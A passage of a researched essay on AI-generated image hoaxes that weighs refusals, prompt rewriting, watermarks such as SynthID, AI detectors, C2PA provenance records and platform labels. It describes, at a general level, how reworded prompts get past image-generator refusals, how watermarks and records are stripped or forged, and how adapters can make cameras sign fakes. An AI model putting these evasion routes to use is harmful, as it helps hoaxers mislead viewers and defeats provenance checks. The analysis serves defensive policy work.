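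The rabbit prompt has the same structure, since its words are innocent and any misuse comes afterwards. Safety tests omit it because it fits no category of banned content, and this test of false refusals was designed to exclude requests that are easy to misuse. A benchmark for harmless hoaxes would need pairs of identical or nearly identical prompts with different stated purposes, and people to judge which prompts a provider should accept.

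### Asking, altering and marking

A provider could have the chatbot ask what a picture is for before making or refusing it, which would supply the information the prompt lacks. A film-maker could explain and carry on. The weakness is that a hoaxer can claim to be a film-maker, and Caddy's receipt suggests that very little explanation may be enough. The question might do more good with people who mean no harm but haven't thought about the consequences. The chatbot could tell a teenager who wants to add a stranger to a photo of the family living room that parents have called the police over such pictures.

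Altering the picture does not depend on honest answers. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 works partly in this way, and so does Google's Nano Banana Pro, according to *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). Its project page describes how Nano Banana Pro changes a risky prompt to produce a milder picture. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through, and the pictures it then produces tend to be highly toxic or disturbing. On the T2ISafety tests, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The gap favours altering over blocking, though the models differ in many other ways.

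Altering a prompt may also keep users from getting what they wanted. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword the harmless prompts about illegal activities and tried them again. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT then refused only 3% of them, down from 74%, and Imagen 3 refused 2%, down from 48%. But only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66% of reworded prompts with sexual content. Adding a safe context, such as a scientific purpose, generally preserved the meaning, while replacing the sensitive words often changed it.

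The sensitive element of a hoax is its realism. A model could turn the rabbits into a cartoon, which would fool nobody but would be useless to a director planning a shot. If it did this without telling the user, they might also think it had misunderstood and keep asking. A short note explaining the change would let them decide whether to go elsewhere.

A much less disruptive change is for the model to stop adding convincing details that the prompt did not mention. Nano Banana Pro added such details for three of NewsGuard's 30 claims. When asked for an MSNBC news broadcast, it included a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace. When asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it added her name. An ordinary user who wants a picture of rabbits will not miss a time stamp they never requested, so leaving out such details does almost no harm.

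A visible watermark leaves the scene as the user wanted it, apart from the logo. In the earlier example, suppose the provider marked the 50,850 pictures that its filter flagged instead of blocking them. The 49,950 harmless users would all get their pictures. If half of the 900 others left the mark on, 450 damaging pictures would carry a warning. Blocking would have stopped all 900, but it would also have refused 49,950 harmless requests. For most everyday scenes, marking seems better than blocking, even though Chomnalez and Rubinson found that anyone can easily crop out the mark on Nano Banana Pro's pictures.

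An even milder option is for a chatbot to make the picture and suggest a caption that says it's a joke, much as ChatGPT suggested honest wording for the fossil. Users could ignore the caption, but an honest user would get more from this than from a refusal.

### When the user can download the model

OpenAI's filters all run on its own computers, so they don't affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run at home. One such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, has no built-in refusals. Cheng and colleagues had to add a separate program that checked the finished pictures, mainly for sexual content, and even then the system blocked only 3% of the harmful prompts. Anyone running the model at home can leave that program out.

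A refusal prevents a hoax only if the person then gives up. Suppose that 600 of the 900 people whose harmful requests the filter stopped make their pictures with a downloaded model instead. The filter has then prevented 300 damaging pictures and refused 49,950 harmless requests, or about 166 for each picture prevented.

Harmless users can also go elsewhere. If two-thirds of them find another model, only 16,650 lose their pictures, and the ratio falls back to about 55 for each damaging picture prevented. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for refusing mainly to the extent that hoaxers are more persistent than other users. Someone who earns money from an account full of fake wildlife has good reason to learn how to use a downloaded model, while someone who wants one picture for a storyboard may not bother.

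Many hoaxers are not persistent. The people behind the homeless-man prank used ordinary consumer products for a joke that would last a few minutes. If those products had refused, some pranksters would have found another tool, but many would probably have lost interest. Refusals by a few popular services could have prevented much of the trouble, even with open-weight models freely available.

The rabbit video is a less promising target for refusals. Imitation security footage hides a model's mistakes, so a hoaxer loses little by switching from the best generator to a free one.

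## Watermarks and detection from the picture alone

Marking a picture instead of refusing to make it works only if the mark reaches someone who can read it. Viewers can see a visible watermark without software, but some providers don't add one for every customer. When Google launched Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, it put a small sparkle on pictures from free users and most subscribers, but not on those from people on its most expensive plan or developers using its AI Studio tool. Both film-makers and hoaxers can therefore pay for pictures without the sparkle.

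A corner logo is also easy to crop out, as NewsGuard found with Nano Banana Pro, and people may remove it by accident when they trim a picture to fit a phone screen. A logo across the middle would survive cropping but spoil the picture, and software can often erase it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) cites 2017 research as evidence that visible marks no longer work. It also notes that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put coloured squares on its pictures, though the company's help pages allowed users to remove them.

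### How a hidden watermark works

Gowal and colleagues built the image version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark. A neural network called the encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small for people to notice. The encoder doesn't depend on which model made the picture, so Google can use it for all its image models and license it to other companies.

A second network, the detector, scores any picture by how much it looks like a marked one. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a watermark.

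Engineers train the two networks together. They give the detector marked and unmarked pictures, many of them distorted at random, and adjust both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes. They also limit how much the encoder may change a picture:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked version, d measures how different the two look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε would make the mark easier for software to find but also easier for people to see.

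The team checked whether the mark was hidden well enough by comparing marked and unmarked versions side by side and trying to pick the marked one. They aimed to be right only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Black-and-white pictures and pictures with little detail were among the hardest to mark invisibly, so imitation night footage may be harder to mark this way than footage of rabbits in a sunny garden.

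The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's model made the picture. In the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long.

The threshold determines how often the detector raises a false alarm. Engineers can set it by running the detector on n pictures that they know are unmarked. When a new picture arrives, they count how many of those n pictures score at least as high. If the count is k, they calculate:

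p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

The software reports a mark only if p is no higher than the false-alarm rate the engineers have chosen. With 999 unmarked pictures for comparison, p can't be lower than one in 1,000. A company that wants no more than one false alarm in a million therefore needs about a million unmarked pictures. Engineers can also set the software to give no answer when a score is neither clearly high nor clearly low.

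### A small error rate and a billion pictures

Gowal and colleagues tested their detector at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would still produce many false alarms on a large social network. If the network checks a billion pictures a day, 50 million of them marked, a detector that finds 99.98% of the marks would correctly flag 49.99 million pictures. It would also wrongly flag 950,000 of the 950 million unmarked pictures each day.

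About 98% of the flags are correct, but the detector still wrongly flags nearly a million genuine photographs and other unmarked pictures a day. If only a million of the billion pictures carried a watermark, about half the flags would be wrong.

With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the network would wrongly flag only 950 pictures a day in the original example. But with a stricter threshold the network misses more watermarks, and the paper's main results do not show how many.

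Google's documents for its public detector give no accuracy rates, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google does acknowledge in them that the detector, in very rare cases, finds a mark where there is none. OpenAI says something similar about its own checking tool, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026): "Errors can happen, but they are rare."

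### Which edits the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested how well SynthID-O, the version for partners, survives editing compared with seven rival watermarks. They put it on 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, first at random strengths and then at the harshest settings. The table shows the share of marks that the detectors found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest | Best rival, harshest |
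|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of picture quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All types | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

StegaStamp, the rival watermark that best survived loss of quality, also left the most visible flaws. Screenshots were not tested separately, but taking one usually resizes and recompresses a picture, and often crops it, so the results for combined edits are probably the closest guide. OpenAI says that watermarks can survive screenshots better than C2PA data.

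These are very good results, but Google tested its own product. Its engineers chose the edits, and the makers of the rival watermarks may not have trained theirs to survive the same ones. The test also used still pictures. A clip like the rabbit video may pass through several apps that each compress it again, so a test of marked videos after several reposts would be more informative about hoaxes.

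A watermark also survives ordinary editing more easily than a deliberate attack, which may try to remove the mark from a fake or forge one on a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. Their main results give no success rate for removal or forgery, so the 99.72% figure does not apply to a determined hoaxer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns that people have made tools they claim can remove SynthID marks, but these claims don't show how often the tools succeed.

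Forgery could do more damage than removal. Removing the mark from a fake rabbit video leaves viewers about where they were before watermarks existed. A forged mark on real footage of a burglary would give the burglar an official-looking test result to support a false claim that the footage was AI-generated. To make forgery harder, Google ties each mark's pattern to its picture, so copying the pattern onto another picture should not work. It has also explored storing a digital fingerprint of each generated picture and requiring both the fingerprint and the mark to match. Storing so many fingerprints is expensive, and the risk of false matches grows with their number.

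Google can update the detector whenever it finds a weakness, but it cannot change the watermarks on pictures people have already published. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo.

### Who adds the mark and who can check for it

A hidden watermark is much more useful if several large providers share it. OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for its earlier generator DALL-E 3, but Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that the company had not released one. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. It now adds SynthID watermarks and C2PA data to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API.

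OpenAI also runs a public website designed to check images, audio files and PDFs for signals from the company's own tools, so it can fail to identify a picture from Google's Gemini as AI-generated.

Google first gave selected journalists and researchers access to its detector website in 2025. In November that year, it let anyone check an image in the Gemini app, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. It opened the website to the public in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, and will add Apple. People can also run checks in Google Search and Chrome.

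For an image, the site reports only whether it found a mark. For a video, it shows which segments contain one, which helps if someone has spliced an artificial scene into real footage. Google limits how many checks a person can make each day and bans automated bulk checking. These limits make the site less useful to small platforms but also hinder attackers who want to study the detector.

When the detector finds a mark, AI probably made or edited the file, but the scene may still be real. For example, someone who asks Gemini to brighten a real photograph of a coyote may get back a marked picture. The mark would have helped the scientists who found AI-retouched birds in their databases, if the photographers had used a tool that adds it.

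### What a missing mark means

Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. The picture may be genuine, may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or may have lost its mark. Wu and colleagues list current image generators from Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance, none of which is among the four companies the detector covers. Anyone can also run Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1 at home, where no provider controls it.

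Suppose that a viewer thinks a clip has a 50% chance of being AI-made, that 60% of AI-made clips carry a mark the detector can find, and that the detector falsely reports a mark in 0.1% of other clips. Finding a mark raises the chance that the clip is AI-made to 99.8%, while finding none lowers it only to 29%.

Hoaxers can choose their tools, so watermarks are probably less common on hoaxes than on other AI pictures. If only 20% of hoaxes carried one, finding no watermark would lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a picture is a hoax from 50% to 44%, which hardly justifies checking. The greater danger is that the viewer reads "not detected" as "real" and trusts a fake more than before.

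### Looking for traces of AI in unmarked pictures

Other detectors try to recognise AI pictures that carry no mark by looking for small statistical irregularities that generators leave behind, perhaps in the texture of a patch of fur. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* that these traces are becoming sparser and more local as generators improve.

They also show that a detector can learn to recognise a picture's subject instead of signs that it was generated. They trained one on real photographs of cats and AI-generated pictures of dogs, then tested it on real dogs and AI-generated cats. Its accuracy fell sharply, because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. To avoid this, their method divides a picture into small patches and converts each into numbers that play down its subject and emphasise irregularities. It then compares the pattern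 of these numbers with that of real photographs. The method did better than other detectors on several standard tests, but it still depends on a generator leaving some trace.

Commercial detectors often fail on real photographs. NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five detectors in April and May on 15 authentic news and satellite images connected with the US-Iran war, and on two AI-edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. The table shows how often each tool classed the images as AI-generated.

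| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result both as nine pictures out of 15, which is 60%, and as 73%.)

Together, the tools wrongly flagged authentic pictures in 10 of 75 results (13.33%), but the rate varied widely between tools. Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms, but they also missed the most heavily edited pictures. They may require stronger evidence before they report AI. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, so a viewer who tries a second tool may end up more confused.

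Fifteen pictures are too few to measure any one tool well. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic pictures as AI-generated would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 authentic pictures right. Hive did fail on a well-known real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking coffee in a café. It rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and people who believed he was dead shared the result as proof.

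ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur and unusual lighting can lead its software to label a real picture as artificial. A co-founder of ScamAI said detectors generally need high resolution. Genuine night-time security footage often has all these faults, so the tools may be least reliable on the kind of clip the rabbit hoax imitated.

Hive did better in a larger test. *SYNCRED-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 600 fake notices, receipts, screenshots and similar pictures, made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, with 450 real ones. It measured how many fakes each system caught while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the real pictures. Three commercial detectors caught 57.6% on average. Hive caught 75.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real pictures. Three free, openly available detectors caught less than 5% on average.

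General chatbots also did badly. Fifteen AI models that can interpret images averaged 10.5%, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69.5%. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what the best chatbots can do now. By majority vote, human volunteers caught 63% of the fakes but also rejected 27% of the real pictures.

Yang and colleagues tested documents and screens from a single generator, and detectors may do better or worse with fake rabbits than with fake receipts. One result is still relevant to imitation security footage. When the fakes looked like photographs of a screen, with glare and reflections, the chatbots flagged 18% of them on average, compared with 34% of clean digital versions. The commercial detectors flagged more of the screen photographs than of the clean versions, 78% against 58%. Making a fake look like a photograph of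 a screen may therefore fool a system that judges whether a scene is plausible, but it may not hide the traces that a specialised detector uses.

### Pictures that nobody thinks to check

Even a perfect detector can't help a viewer who doesn't use it. *BAI (Believable AI Imagery)* (2026), a preprint about artificial pictures of ordinary things, argues that this is the main problem with such pictures. People normally accept what they see unless something makes them suspicious, and a picture of a car park or a meeting room gives them no reason to be. Advice to zoom in or check the source helps only people who are already suspicious. Having an expert check every such picture would cost far more than most of them are worth.

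The author used an OpenAI model to make more than 100 pictures of this kind in spring 2026, before the company announced it was adding SynthID. In more than 100 informal checks on X, none of the pictures carried an AI notice. The author also asked Gemini about 39 of them. It labeled 17 as AI-generated, 12 as likely AI-generated, and 10 as probably real photographs. For one picture of a fake office notice, it cited the paper's shadow and slight bend as evidence that the photograph was real. Gemini sometimes gave different answers about the same picture.

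The author chose pictures that looked ordinary and does not present these counts as error rates. The counts show that such pictures can get past a check, but not how often people fail to check. For that part of the argument, the author relies on earlier research about trust and on the effort checking takes, and did not observe any viewers.

It also fits some hoaxes better than others. A fake car park can go unnoticed in a report, while the rabbit clip was meant to attract attention, and fact-checkers examined it within days. But most of its viewers had just as little reason to save the video, find a detector and upload it.

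People check far fewer pictures than they generate. Google says people make a million SynthID checks a day, according to Rijo, while OpenAI's users alone make about 570 million images a day. The rabbit clip had 57 million views in one day. Even if every check that day had been of the clip, at today's rate there would have been one check for every 57 views.

A hidden watermark therefore gives the ordinary viewer of a harmless hoax very little direct help. It is much more useful to the few people who check for it, because they can tell others. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which Google's detector helped debunk a fake photograph of a senator in hospital. A commenter who posts a positive result under a rabbit video could likewise inform viewers who read the comments, but not those who see a copy elsewhere.

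Viewers would benefit far more if platforms checked for marks automatically, because nobody would have to be suspicious first. Gowal and colleagues expect software to check most of the content shared online. Providers have good reason to mark every realistic picture, because a film-maker's audience can't see the mark and adding it takes little time. The team aims to lengthen the time it takes to make a picture by less than 10%.

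## C2PA: signed records of where a file came from

A C2PA record lists the steps that produced a file, so unlike a watermark, it can show whether AI invented a garden or only brightened a photograph of a real one. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that publishes the standard. The group drew on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It had more than 500 members by July 2026, as it reported in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). Membership is voluntary, and the standard works only where companies choose to use it.

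### How a record works

A record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program made it, when, and what somebody did to it afterwards. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the whole record a manifest.

Every record must include a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the contents of the file. Repeating the calculation gives the same string unless the contents have changed, even by a single pixel. If someone copies the record onto another picture, the hash won't match that picture, and software can detect the mismatch.

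The program that makes the record then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to calculate the signature from the claim. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that this private key produced the signature and that the claim has not changed since. If a hoaxer changes "made by AI" to "taken with a camera", the new statement no longer matches the claim. If the hoaxer also rewrites the claim, the signature no longer matches it, and only someone with the private key can make a new one.

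The hoaxer could still throw the record away and sign a new one with a home-made key. To guard against this, C2PA keeps a trust list of certification authorities, which issue certificates linking a public key to a particular product. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a site belongs to a bank. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that approved software must check whether a record's certificate traces back to an authority on the list. A certificate the hoaxer made would not, so the software would not treat the signer as trusted.

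Certificates expire, but a record can carry a time-stamp from an independent service. The time-stamp proves that the record existed while the certificate was valid, so people can still check the signature years later.

### One garden picture, from prompt to feed

Suppose someone asks a generator for rabbits on a garden trampoline at night. If the provider follows the examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the record will contain the action "created", the date and time, the generator's name and version, and the code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model made the whole picture. The provider can also choose to record the prompt, though many users would object. If the user had typed "so I can convince my sister they were in our garden", the signed record could then include that plan.

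The user next opens the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA and darkens the lawn. The program keeps the first record and adds a second, with a new hash and its own signature. The second record contains an "opened" action, which points back to the original picture, and an "edited" action with a code for human edits. Because the second record describes only the darkening, a checker has to follow the link to the first to find out that AI made the rabbits. Later programs can remove some statements, perhaps to protect privacy, but they have to declare the removal and can't rewrite a statement.

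If the user had added AI-generated rabbits to a real photograph of the garden, the record could describe the image as a photograph combined with AI-generated material and mark where the rabbits are.

An editing program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the record, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the file. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not how.

A screenshot contains neither record. If OpenAI's model made the picture and the watermark survived, OpenAI's public checker could still identify it as OpenAI's, but the history of edits would be gone.

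Uploading the original file usually has the same effect. Social networks make smaller, compressed copies of each picture, which look the same but contain different data, so the old hash no longer matches. A network could add its own record describing the resizing and pointing back to the original, but most discard the existing one instead. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* describes losing the record during uploading or format conversion as the most common way Content Credentials fail.

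### What a valid record proves

If the garden picture arrives with its record intact and a checker approves it, the viewer knows that a program on the trust list described the picture as AI-made and that the file has not changed since. The check covers whether the record is properly formed, untampered with and signed by a trusted source, but not whether its contents are true (C2PA, 2025), so the viewer has to rely on the signer for that. OpenAI is a good source on whether the rabbits are AI-made because it knows what its own model produced and has no obvious reason to call a real photograph fake.

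The signer is normally a product rather than the person who posts the picture. In January 2024, C2PA changed the standard so that its trust list covers certificates for hardware and software, and removed several features for identifying people. A record on the rabbit clip could therefore have identified the generator, but it would not have verified who was behind @rachelthecatlovers.

The hash does not cover the caption either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 critique of the standard, distinguishes a file's history from its authenticity, meaning whether it truthfully represents real events, and finds that C2PA offers evidence only about the history. A signed photograph of real waves at Gordon's Bay would still pass every check if someone reposted it years later as today's weather. The date in the record would reveal the mistake, but only to a viewer who opened the record.

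AI-made pictures are an easier case because the record can directly contradict the caption. If the record shows that a generator made the picture from scratch, the caption "Just checked the home security cam" can't be true.

Viewers also have to find the record. Platforms and apps can show a small "Cr" icon that opens it, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a forger can paste the icon onto a picture that has no record. Even a real icon doesn't mean a picture is a photograph, since AI-made pictures carry it too.

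### Finding a record that has come off

A hidden watermark can help recover a lost record. The provider stores a copy of the record in an online database and puts an identifier for it in the watermark. If the watermark survives a screenshot, checking software can read the identifier, look up the original record and show it.

A fingerprint does a similar job without changing the picture. Software calculates it from what the picture looks like, so near-copies get similar fingerprints, whereas a hash changes completely after the slightest edit. A resized copy of the rabbits can still match the stored fingerprint. A different picture that looks very similar might also match, and C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. Imitation security footage could produce false matches, because many clips may show similar dark gardens from similar angles.

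Both methods work only if somebody has stored the record, and storing it is optional. There is no central database, and in September 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how a checker should find the database that holds a given record. If the companies behind the large generators and platforms agreed on a way to do this, a label could reappear on a reposted hoax even after several people had saved and re-uploaded it.

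### What platforms did with marked files

In October 2025, a reporter made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its record included the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the record, as The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

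YouTube's result shows that a platform can read the record when a file is uploaded, add its own notice and then discard the record. An Adobe executive told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A clear notice may be enough for viewers, but fact-checkers lose the record's details, and anyone who downloads the clip gets an unmarked file.

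Indicator ran a larger test that month to see how often platforms label AI-made content. It published 516 posts with AI-made pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

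Indicator repeated the exercise in early 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines the rates in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with the analysis in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media.

| Platform | Share labelled | Whose files it recognised |
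|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. Instead of a C2PA record, Meta's generator put a simpler, unsigned tag in the file, which LinkedIn apparently didn't read. Instagram seemed to read that tag but not C2PA records. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the more complex kind of C2PA record that Google used. If each provider supplied a third of the files, a platform that missed all the files from one provider would score 67%, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did.

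It is encouraging that engineers can fix these failures with existing technology. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. But Indicator also found that the device used for uploading affected the result, so shared formats alone would not solve the problem. The audits also tested the best case, files straight from the generator. Results would be worse for a hoax that had been screenshotted.

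In later tests, providers still marked their files differently. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined files from several generators before they were uploaded to four platforms. An image from ChatGPT had C2PA data and a SynthID watermark, an image and a video from xAI's Grok had C2PA data but no SynthID, and an image from Meta had only the simpler tag.

Coalition membership has not reliably predicted what a platform does. Google and Meta were on the steering committee when their platforms did badly in the 2025 tests. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), but only another audit can show whether its viewers see more notices.

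### Who signs files now

In mid-2025, C2PA opened a conformance programme to test products that make or check records. A company signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence of how its product works, such as diagrams and documentation, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Products that pass go on a public list, and those that make records can get a certificate that leads back to the trust list. The certificate also shows how well the product protects its private key. This gives viewers a reason to trust the signing software, but the programme doesn't require platforms to display the result.

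OpenAI takes part in the programme, and Adobe builds the records into its creative software. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign photographs. Google's Pixel 10 phones followed in 2025 and sign every photo taken with their built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), who announced the feature for Google, report that the app reached the programme's highest security level. By October 2026, Apple was also engaging with such efforts, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026). Apple's involvement matters because so many people take pictures with iPhones.

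The Pixel records the origin of ordinary photographs as well as AI edits, whereas many earlier products marked only AI-made pictures. Google Photos can show viewers "Media captured with a camera" or "Edited with AI tools", along with the name of the company that supplied the information. If an outside app recorded an edit without specifying whether it used AI, the notice is "May have been edited by AI tools".

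### Signing real footage instead

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, thinks the industry should put more effort into marking real pictures. In a post at the end of 2025, quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he predicted that platforms would get worse at identifying AI content as AI improved, and that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". By "fingerprint" he meant a signature that the camera adds when it takes the picture. The proposal is convenient for Meta, because Instagram had one of the worst records for labelling AI content, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

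There are good reasons to sign real photos at capture. Anyone can remove the record from an AI-made picture, which then looks like the millions of pictures that never had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing records will work until people treat a missing record as suspicious, which would require records on real pictures too. Signing at capture also helps against generators that will never mark their output. A hoaxer with a downloaded model can leave out the AI mark, but can't easily add a valid signature from a Pixel phone.

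News organisations are particularly interested in C2PA. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese report on a conference in Tokyo, describes how C2PA's role is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real, with Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example. SecurityBrief UK reports that Meta plans to label camera-made pictures on Instagram, including those from Pixel phones.

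As more cameras sign their files, a real clip from an old phone that can't sign becomes easier to mistake for a fake. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 clips are real and 300 are fake, that no fake has a camera signature, and that signatures survive uploading. If cameras sign 10% of the real clips, 630 real clips and 300 fakes are unsigned, so an unsigned clip is 68% likely to be real. If cameras sign 90%, only 70 real clips and 300 fakes are unsigned, and the likelihood falls to 19%.

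These numbers are invented, but the effect follows whenever signing spreads among real clips but not fakes. It would most affect people who can't afford new phones, and everyone's older pictures. Arosha Bandara, who studies labels at Britain's Open University, told the Washington Post of a possible "dystopia" in which people have to mistrust all footage until someone authenticates it.

Some people have good reasons to leave a signature off a file. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary-maker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The C2PA record could help someone identify her, even though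 she used no AI.

C2PA lets people remove sensitive details, but the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that a company that builds the standard into its product could override those protections. Good design reduces the danger. Google, for example, says it issues the Pixel's certificates so that nobody can link pictures to one another or to the person who took them. The documentary-maker's problem came from the details her software collected, and a camera doesn't need those details to sign a picture.

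A camera's signature also can't be trusted if someone extracts the camera's private key. Yejun Jang's *Signing Right Away* (2025) reports that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted keys from Canon and Nikon cameras that used older signing systems. Anyone with such a key could sign a fake as if the camera had taken it. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* cites a more recent failure in the signing process of Nikon's Z6 III, in September 2025. An authority can revoke a certificate after a failure like this, but that also affects honest owners who rely on the certificate.

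An attacker may not need the key. In most phones and cameras, the image sensor sends its data to the processor without encryption or any proof of where it came from. Yejun Jang describes how someone could use a cheap, openly sold adapter to feed in a video from a computer instead. The phone would then sign the fake as its own footage. He proposes encrypting the connection and signing pictures inside a protected part of the processor. This would block the adapter attack, but someone could still get a genuine signature by pointing an unmodified camera at a very good screen.

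Few people would go to that trouble for a harmless hoax about rabbits. Someone who wants to fake court evidence or start a panic might, and viewers who had learned to trust the camera signature would be easier to fool.

### What each strategy would do for a harmless hoax

If a generator had attached a record to the rabbit clip and TikTok had read it and displayed a clear notice, every viewer could have known within seconds that the scene was artificial. That would work best when nobody is trying to deceive, because a person who posts an AI clip and forgets to mention where it came from will probably upload the original file with the record attached. A determined hoaxer can remove the record by filming or recording the screen. Anyone who downloads the clip from a platform that strips records will also repost it unmarked, without meaning to.

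Signing at capture would do almost nothing for those viewers. The rabbit video would have no camera signature, but neither would most real animal clips, and people enjoying a video rarely check for one. Signing would instead help people with real footage show that a camera had recorded it, such as the owner of the genuine coyote clip or someone whose burglary footage the burglar dismisses as AI. This is the more useful kind of help if the worry is that harmless fakes gradually make people doubt everything, provided viewers don't come to assume that every unsigned clip is fake.

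The two strategies can be used together because one standard covers both. A provider can't control other people's cameras, but it can attach a record to every picture it makes without changing how the picture looks. IPTC recommends that providers use both the C2PA record and the simpler tag, because some platforms read only one of them.

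## What labels do to the people who see them

A viewer who reads a label may still believe something false. Suppose the rabbit clip had carried the words "AI-generated" above its caption, "Just checked the home security cam". Many viewers would have concluded that there were no rabbits. Others might have thought that a camera had filmed real rabbits and that its owner had used AI to brighten the picture. The label would have accurately described how the clip was made but left open whether the event had happened.

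Researchers call this a process-based label. A harm-based label instead warns that the content may mislead. On the rabbit clip, it might read "This event did not happen". *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) credits the distinction to Wittenberg and colleagues. Some posts need only one of these labels. If a newspaper illustrates a true story about garden rabbits with an AI picture, readers should know where the picture came from, but a warning that the story is false would be wrong. If someone posts a real photograph of a neighbour's rabbits and claims they were in his own garden, the post needs a warning, but an AI label would be inaccurate.

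Software can add a process-based label automatically when it finds a watermark or a C2PA record. A harm-based label requires someone to find out what happened, and few people will do that for a clip of rabbits.

A label's wording can blur the difference between how content was made and whether it was meant to mislead. In research by Epstein and colleagues, people correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A film student who posts a harmless scene might therefore accept the label "AI Generated" but resent "Deepfake".

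### The bridge collapse at Zhangjiajie

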